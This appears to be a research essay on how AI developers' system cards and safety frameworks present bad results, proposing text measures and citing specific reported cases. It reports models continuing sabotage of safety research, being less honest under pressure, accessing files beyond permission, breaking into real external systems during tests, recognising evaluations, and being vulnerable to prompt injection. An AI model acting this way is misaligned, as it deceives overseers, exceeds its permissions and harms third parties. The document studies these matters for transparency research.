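| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 | 2 | 8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 14.5 | 2 | 1 | None listed |

Anthropic's card was nearly four times as long as OpenAI's, but it had only about twice as many pages on dangerous capabilities and fewer on outside evaluations. It was also about seven times as long as Google's. But Anthropic had separately published a 25-page report on its safeguards, and Google a 45-page paper on whether its models could deceive their overseers. With these included, Anthropic's total was less than two and a half times Google's.

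The institute also rated how detailed each account was. Anthropic and Google both got a "high" rating for describing their tests of whether a model could do AI research, although Anthropic used 13 pages and Google three. Google needed less space because it used a published set of tasks. For Llama 4, the institute found minimal detail and no numerical results on chemical and biological weapons or hacking.

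Some developers published even less. The institute found no relevant card for xAI's Grok 3 and no safety evaluations in DeepSeek's 22-page report on R1. Zhipu AI's 12.5-page report on GLM-4 gave one page to safety. By the end of 2025, xAI was publishing safety information for Grok 4.1, so the comparison no longer reliably shows which developers have cards.

### How to measure hedging and specificity

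Three simple measures suit these documents:

hedges per 1,000 words = 1,000 × hedges / words

specifics per 1,000 words = 1,000 × (numbers + named tests) / words

evidence share = claims with evidence attached / all claims

The first measure needs a list of hedges. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) includes one for measuring how confident AI models sound when they give moral advice. It contains words such as "seems", "appears", "perhaps" and "possibly". Nobody has tested the list on system cards.

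A 44-word passage from the summary of the Sonnet 5 card shows how the measures work. It concerns evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model that recognises tests might behave well only during them, so its good results would be weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

| Part of the passage | Words | Listed hedges | Numbers and named tests |
|---|---|---|---|
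| "Verbalized evaluation awareness is significantly higher than in prior models" | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| "the model's internal representations appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real usage" | 13 | 1 | 0 |
| "Evaluation awareness has so far shown only modest behavioral effects" | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| A statement that Anthropic will watch the trend closely | 11 | 0 | 0 |

The 44-word passage contains one listed hedge, "appear", which gives a score of about 23 hedges per 1,000 words. If the list also included "largely" and "so far", the score would be 68. Each hedge changes the score so much in a passage this short that the measure is suitable only for much longer texts.

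The passage scores zero for specificity because it has no numbers and names no tests. Its evidence share is also zero, because none of its three factual claims has evidence beside it. But the passage is a summary, and the card's section on evaluation awareness begins on page 90. If that section supports all three claims, counting it would make the evidence share 100 percent. A researcher therefore has to decide how far from a claim evidence can be and still count. A sensible rule would be to accept evidence anywhere in the card but record whether the passage tells readers where to find it.

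The word "appear" is probably justified, because researchers infer what a model recognises from patterns in its internal activity, and they can be wrong. If Anthropic wrote that the model distinguishes tests from real use, it would be claiming more than it knows. A more helpful version might be, "A program that read the model's internal activity correctly identified 88 percent of 500 tests." (These figures are invented.) That sentence has no hedges, and its two numbers let a reader judge how strong the evidence is.

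Hedges can also make a card more alarming. Anthropic judges that Sonnet 5 would give only limited help to people who otherwise couldn't develop chemical or biological weapons, but adds that it is uncertain how far the model "may" speed up the work of experts. Without that qualification, the card would be more reassuring. Researchers should record whether each hedge weakens good news or bad news, since a simple count doesn't distinguish the two.

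These measures would also miss some important changes of wording. In September 2026 Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", which affects neither the hedge count nor the number count.

Capability tests inflate specificity scores. In a 49-word passage about Toolathlon, a test of how well models use software tools, Anthropic gives five percentage scores, or about 100 numbers per 1,000 words. The passage also contains six version numbers, as in "Sonnet 4.6", and a program that counted those too would more than double the specificity score. Siano and Wysocki avoided this kind of error in 10-Ks by counting only numbers with a unit attached. For system cards, researchers should also score the safety sections separately, because otherwise a developer could raise its specificity score by adding coding results.

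The closest thing to a study of change over time is Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, which compares the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic. It reports that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about contaminated training data, which includes the answers to a test and so makes the model's score too high. Someone who only counted the numbers in a 319-page card could easily miss this loss of specificity.

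### Is the expected information there?

Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, measured completeness instead. They first examined documents for five leading models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They found 947 different section names, including 97 for information about how to use a model. Because headings vary this much, a reader has to search the whole document to confirm that something, such as child safety tests, is missing.

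Mamirov and colleagues then listed the topics that documentation should cover and assigned them 100 points in total, including 45 for safety evaluations and critical risks. For each of 50 models, a program searched public sources, and three language models voted on whether each topic was covered in detail, merely mentioned or absent.

The 50 models lost the most points on deceptive behaviour (148, or 74 percent of those available), hallucinations, or made-up answers (124, or 62 percent), and child safety (116, or 58 percent). Each of these topics was worth four points per model, or 200 in total. The ranking depends partly on the weights. The models could lose at most 50 points on a topic worth one point each, so that topic could not rank near the top even if every developer ignored it.

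The scores for individual developers are harder to trust. Meta and xAI were among the developers that scored about 80 percent, although the Future of Life Institute had found almost no detail on dangerous capabilities in Meta's card for Llama 4. The institute's later *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave xAI a failing grade for safety overall. A developer can describe its tests fully and still have poor safety practices, and a language model's rating of how well a card covers a topic doesn't show whether the reported results are true.

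### The claims in the GPT-5 card

Khuu and colleagues came closest to measuring the evidence behind individual claims. Two of them read the GPT-5 card and marked every statement about what the system could or couldn't do, or about a threat that OpenAI had reduced. They settled on 74 claims in about ten hours of meetings with a third expert, and inferred from them 22 safety requirements that OpenAI seemed to be trying to meet.

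Twenty-nine of the 74 claims concerned chemical and biological weapons, while fairness and support for multiple languages had one each. OpenAI gave the results of one test of social bias but did not define fairness. On users' emotional dependence, it described plans for research but gave no evidence about GPT-5.

Support also varied within the largest topic, "Biological and Chemical". OpenAI reported several kinds of evidence on whether GPT-5 could help someone make a biological weapon, but for chemical weapons it relied mostly on safeguards that block dangerous answers. A reader who saw only the combined heading could easily miss the difference. OpenAI also mentioned 12 independent experts with PhDs but didn't name them or explain why not.

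These findings are useful, but some of the requirements are the researchers' own guesses. One is that GPT-5 "shall maximize its self-improvement capabilities" within a defined scope, although OpenAI tests self-improvement because it could be dangerous. Khuu and colleagues counted the claims related to each requirement but did not calculate what share had adequate evidence. To find out whether that share is rising or falling, researchers would have to apply the same rules to several cards from the same developer, ideally without knowing which card each claim came from.

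## Do AI system cards show the signs found in corporate reports?

Individual system cards show some of the signs found in corporate reports. Developers have put good results first, left a bad result out of a summary and shown a badly drawn chart at a launch. Each case has a plausible innocent explanation, though, and nobody has tested whether developers write differently when a model's safety results get worse. The best systematic evidence is about developers' safety frameworks rather than their system cards.

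### Bad results beneath a good headline

Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian institute, compared Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. They noted that Mythos 5 was less safe than earlier models in three ways. It was more likely to compromise safety research, easier to attack through hidden instructions and worse at handling conversations about self-harm. Anthropic reported all three, but the researchers thought it gave them little prominence beneath a reassuring headline. They call this the clearest sign that Anthropic presented the model as better than the evidence shows.

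Simula found declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 comparable to those in Anthropic's, and similar limitations in Google's cards. It also credited Anthropic with disclosing more than its competitors about contaminated training data and about how its models compare with other companies' models.

Of the three declines, the criticism is weakest for self-harm, because Anthropic states in the card's executive summary that there were "some regressions" in this area.

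The finding on safety research comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body whose conclusions appear in Anthropic's card. The institute gave the model a record of work that appeared to show it had already begun to sabotage a safety project, then tested whether it would continue. Mythos 5 did so 14 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for its predecessor, Mythos Preview. When Mythos 5 started from scratch, it never sabotaged the research. Simula's summary gives the sevenfold increase without mentioning the earlier sabotage in the record, which makes the result sound worse than it was. But Anthropic left the result out of the executive summary, although the institute called the increase noteworthy. In a longer list of findings on page 100, Anthropic mentioned the tendency without the percentages and said it was not "fully novel or actively dangerous".

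Simula's criticism is strongest for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read. An email might, for instance, contain a command to forward the user's private messages. The card contains four prompt injection tests, and the table shows how often attacks succeeded against each model when it could reason before answering.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | In the executive summary? |
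|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside benchmark by Gray Swan (100 attempts) | 4.8% | 6.1% | 9.6% | Yes, as the best result yet |
| Coding, with safeguards | 0.41% | 0.0% | 2.09% | Yes |
| Using a computer, with safeguards | 0.46% | 0.32% | 5.11% | Yes |
| Using a web browser, with safeguards | 6.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% | No |

Mythos 5 did worse than both earlier models only on the browser test, which is also the only test missing from the summary. Anthropic highlighted the model's result on Gray Swan's benchmark, but says later in the card that benchmarks made of fixed attacks can give a false sense of security, and that Claude models had been at or near the top of this one for several releases.

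A reasonable defence is that Anthropic designed this part of the card to measure the model itself, and without safeguards Mythos 5 fell between the two earlier models in the browser test as well. Anthropic had also developed new safeguards that stopped every attack in that test, so the writers may have considered the problem solved. But those safeguards were not yet in use, so someone deciding at launch whether to let the model browse the web needed the 6.5 percent figure.

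Anthropic checked its own candour in a way that has no obvious counterpart in annual reports. It gave Mythos Preview access to many of the company's internal message channels and asked whether a draft of the alignment section matched what staff were saying. According to the model's review, the draft included every substantive concern it had found, with numbers. Anthropic thought the review was slightly too favourable. The review is weak evidence because the reviewer was Anthropic's own product and did not look at the executive summary or the browser test. An independent auditor with the same access could provide much better evidence.

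### Good news first

In the summary of the Sonnet 5 card, Anthropic wrote that the model "poses very low alignment risk, though higher than for previous Sonnet models". The main clause gives the low risk, and the increase comes after it. Six of the summary's sentences on safety combine a good result with a bad one, and all six give the good one first. In one of them, Anthropic described several measures as "all improved, with a few minor regressions".

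The writers may have put the level of risk before the change in risk because someone choosing a model cares more about how risky it is than about whether the risk has risen. Cheng and colleagues found that companies usually put good news first in earnings releases too, but found no sign that this misled investors. The phrase about Sonnet models is also short, plain and on the first page of the summary, so it is hardly hidden.

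Anthropic doesn't always soften bad news in this way. In the summary of the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says that Mythos 5.1 is "less honest under pressure than recent Claude models". It also reports that the model exploited a weakness in an outside tester's system to read files it should not have accessed.

The choice of comparison deserves as much attention as the order. In the Fable 5 card, Anthropic described Mythos 5's behaviour as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's and slightly behind Mythos Preview's. In the alignment passage of its launch announcement, Anthropic gave only the first comparison, calling the level of misaligned behaviour "low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8". That comparison was relevant to most customers, who could use Opus 4.8 but not Mythos Preview, and it was also the more flattering of the two.

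### Who gets the blame

During security tests in 2026, Claude models broke into the real systems of outside organisations. Anthropic has explained these incidents three times, so readers can see how its account of the causes changed. A researcher can classify the causes it gave in the same way as those in a shareholder letter. The model's behaviour counts as an internal cause because Anthropic trained the model.

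| Cause | Inside or outside | July account | September account |
|---|---|---|---|
| A faulty setup left the tests connected to the internet | Shared with the partner that built the tests | Main cause | Still a cause |
| The models believed they were in a simulation | Inside, but partly an excuse | Main cause | Anthropic withdraws its confidence in this |
| The models reasoned with a bias towards continuing | Inside | Described for one model, but not as the main problem | Main cause |
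| The models were reckless | Inside | One model "fell short of ideal behaviour", in substance | Main cause |
| Anthropic's tests before release missed the problem | Inside | Not given | Given |

In its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment. (A harness is the software that surrounds a model during a test.) It blamed a misunderstanding with its partner, though it also listed checks that both companies could have made. In an August 31 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it again mentioned a faulty setup in a third party's environment. TechSpot quotes the company as also admitting a "failure of operational security" and models that were not "perfectly aligned".

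By September, Anthropic had run experiments on the transcripts. When researchers added clearer signs that Mythos 5 was on the real internet, the model mostly continued the attack, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on the model's statements.

Anthropic's first account fits the self-serving pattern better than its last one. Haste could explain the difference, since Anthropic published the first account six days after staff identified the first three incidents on July 24, before it had run the experiments. Anthropic also published evidence against its original explanation, which a company trying to protect that explanation would have had little reason to do.

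The September assessment still contains a milder version of the pattern. Anthropic suggests that its updated training made newer models less prone to biased reasoning, and supports this with an experiment in which extra alignment training reduced the behaviour. This gives an internal cause for a good result, but Anthropic found no definite root cause for Mythos 5's bad result. The assessment also accompanied its admission with good news about newer models. In a simulation of one incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, compared with about 30 percent for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. An admission like this, or like Immelt's apology at General Electric, can imply that the company is already fixing the fault.

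One event at one company isn't enough to show a habit. An outside investigation would be a better check on Anthropic's explanation, and METR, an independent evaluator, has agreed to conduct one with access to transcripts and staff.

### Charts and dates

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it showed a chart of test scores whose bars didn't match their numbers. FlowingData (2025) pointed out that the bar for 69.1 percent was as tall as the bar for 30.8 percent, and the bar for 52.8 percent was taller than both. The 69.1 percent score belonged to o3, an older OpenAI model, so the mistake made GPT-5's lead look bigger. The discrepancy index for the two equal bars is −100, because the chart showed none of the difference between their scores.

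A second chart, on how often models deceived users, had a bar labeled 50.0 percent that was shorter than the bar labeled 47.4 percent. Here the wrong part was GPT-5's label of 50.0 percent, which made the model look worse than it was. OpenAI's written announcement gave the rate as 16.5 percent. The error in the first chart had made GPT-5 look better, and errors in both directions are what we would expect from carelessness. OpenAI had also printed the numbers on the bars, where anyone could catch the mistake.

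These charts came from a livestream, not the system card. Researchers looking for bias in cards would have to measure many charts and count how often the distortions favour the developer, as Beattie and Jones did for annual reports. They would also need to separate real distortions from harmless choices. In the Fable 5 card, for instance, Anthropic often cut off the top of the vertical axis, and said so. This makes small differences easier to see, including unfavourable ones, and doesn't change the ratio between two bars.

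Publishing a system card late is the closest equivalent to releasing bad news on a quiet day. Google made an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later, after most of the launch coverage was over. Google regarded the model as experimental, which is a reasonable explanation for the delay if it treats every experimental release the same way. A delay would be more suspicious if a developer published late only after bad safety results.

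Publishing on time also has a drawback. Anthropic dated the Fable 5 card June 9, 2026, the day it launched the model, so journalists faced 319 pages and a new product at once. But users first need the information on launch day. Anthropic updated the card two days later and listed the corrections at the front, including corrections to figures where it had confused the two models' names.

### Promises that change without notice

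The evidence on safety frameworks is more systematic. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34 percent. Most developers used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. Stelling and colleagues accept that some flexibility may be practical while the technology is so uncertain. They also found that some commitments had become weaker, and noted that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adjustment from a weakening unless the developer lists and justifies its changes.

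Zhu measured how often developers identify such changes by tracing 710 commitments through twelve revisions and comparing each version of a framework with the next. A change counted as material if it altered a commitment's scope, threshold, responsible party, strength, disclosure or consequences. For each material change, Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the developer's account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

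Suppose a developer drops a promise to let outsiders test its models for hacking ability. If it says so, it has announced the change. If it says only that it has "updated its approach to external testing", it has partly announced it. If it doesn't mention the subject, the change is silent. Zhu's strict rate counts the last two cases as silent, and the lenient rate counts only the last:

strict rate = (118 silent + 134 partly announced) / 392 material changes = 64%

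lenient rate = 118 / 392 = 30%

These figures cover eight revisions. The other four were all by xAI, which published no account of them.

Excluding newly added commitments, 75 percent of the material changes weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. On the strict count, 70 percent of these changes were made silently, compared with 52 percent of the changes that strengthened a commitment. In one case, Google DeepMind's definition of a dangerous acceleration of AI research had given a doubling of the earlier pace as an example. The company deleted the figure and announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

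Anthropic published a marked-up copy of the old text for five of its seven revisions, so none of the changes in those five were silent. It did not publish one for its largest revision, in which 58 of 86 material changes were silent on the strict count. One of the changes it never identified removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

We would expect even honest staff to leave some changes out of a summary, because people tend to describe the themes they had in mind and overlook individual clauses. But this doesn't explain why they would overlook weakened promises more often than strengthened ones. Zhu thinks the difference is consistent with organisations describing what they add more readily than what they loosen, but doesn't infer intent, since the writers may just be enthusiastic about the new measures.

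The difference between 70 and 52 percent is less certain than Zhu's significance test suggests, because the test treats every change as independent even though the changes come from only eight revisions. Weakened commitments were more often silent in seven of the eight. If direction made no difference, a split at least that uneven, either way, would occur by chance about 7 percent of the time.

The coding could also contain errors. Claude models did the first pass and all the reliability checks, and Zhu, who wrote the rules, settled the disputes. No other person coded the changes independently. Two further Claude models recoded a sample of fifty and agreed closely with Zhu about which changes were material. Agreement about which changes the developer had announced was lower, below the usual minimum even for tentative conclusions. The two models' strict rates were 52 and 55 percent, against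 Zhu's 58 percent for the same sample, so the overall result didn't depend much on the coder.

Zhu excluded system cards because they describe how a developer applied its policy at one point in time. So a developer could be frank in its cards and still weaken its framework without saying so, or the reverse.

### How to test system cards

A proper test would first define bad news without looking at the prose. One team could read only the tables of results and mark a result as bad news if the new model scored lower than the developer's previous model on the same test by more than the margin of error. The team would also mark every dangerous-capability threshold the model had crossed. A second team, who hadn't seen these marks, would then score the text.

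Some results are both good and bad. In one test in the Fable 5 card, Mythos 5 refused 90 percent of malicious coding requests, down from 95 percent for Opus 4.8, but it completed more of the legitimate ones. Researchers should record these as two results. Higher biology scores are also both good and bad, since they please customers but worry safety researchers.

Developers also choose which tests to run and how to define them. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) examines how the leading developers report whether an overseer can catch misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. OpenAI disclosed a notable decline for GPT-6 Astra, but Anthropic defines and measures the concepts differently, so readers can't easily compare the two. It is therefore safer to compare each developer's new card with its earlier ones. Researchers should also list every test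 dropped since the last card and check whether the developer gave a reason. Anthropic gave one in the Fable 5 card for leaving out half of Gray Swan's benchmark.

House style is another reason to compare each developer's cards with one another. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that the text of model cards clusters by developer, and that a model's popularity is almost unrelated to how thorough its card is. Researchers would also need to control for the number of models in the card, the number of tests, how capable the model is, whether the card is an addendum, and which laws applied at the time.

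The most useful comparison is between sections of the same card. The sections share a developer, a publication date and often a model, so none of these can explain a difference between them. For each result, researchers could record:

- whether it appears in the executive summary, and on which page the details are
- the Fog score of the passage, and its length relative to the number of tests it covers
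- how often the writers use hedges, and whether they give the number or only describe it
- whether the comparison is with the best earlier model or a weaker one

They would then calculate the difference between worsened and improved results on each measure. If developers are only being thorough, they should give worsened results longer passages with more numbers and examples, and be as likely to include them in the summary as improved ones. If developers are concealing bad news, they should describe worsened results more vaguely and include them in the summary less often. Samadi's *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* suggests also measuring whether a reader can follow a safety claim from the test result through the threshold and safeguards to the decision to release the model.

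Much of the method for checking system cards for these signs already exists. *Assessing Post-Reform Changes in Risk Disclosure Quality* (2026) uses paired tests and six text measures to study Japanese companies' risk disclosures after a reform. It also explains how to swap in other measures, such as the Fog Index, when studying other documents.

### There are too few cards to compare whole documents

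Researchers might prefer to repeat Li's study, comparing whole cards for models with bad safety results and whole cards for models with good ones. The number of cards they need depends on the size of the effect and on how much cards differ anyway:

cards per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (spread / effect)²

The 1.96 comes from the usual standard of statistical significance. The 0.84 gives the study 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect if it exists. If system cards resembled 10-Ks, the calculation would use Li's effects and spreads:

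| Measure | Effect | Spread | Cards needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog Index | 0.163 points | 1.4 points | About 1,160 |
| Length | 0.184 log points | 0.7 log points | About 230 |

A study of Fog scores would therefore need about 2,320 cards in all. Anthropic recently published four in twelve weeks, or about 17 a year. If twelve developers kept up that pace, they would take about 11 years to publish that many, and the way they write cards would change long before then. The study of length would take a little over two years, but cards from the same developer resemble each other, so more cards would actually be needed.

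With a more realistic 20 cards in each group, a study would have the same chance of detecting a difference only if the gap were about 1.2 Fog points, or if the cards with bad news were about 86 percent longer. Effects of that size are possible, since developers have more freedom than companies filing a 10-K. But finding no difference in a study this small would be weak evidence that developers don't obscure bad results.

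Comparing sections within cards needs fewer documents. If the Fog scores of two sections in the same card correlate at 0.5, about 580 pairs of sections would be enough, and a long card might contain ten. This estimate is too low, because scores for short passages vary more and pairs from the same card aren't independent.

Omission would be easier to detect than difficult prose. If developers left 70 percent of worsened results and 52 percent of improved ones out of their summaries, researchers could detect the difference with about 115 results of each kind, or somewhat more to allow for related results. Zhu found the same gap for silent changes in frameworks. The automated audit in Anthropic's Fable 5 card alone scores the model's behaviour on several dozen measures, so a handful of long cards might contain enough results.
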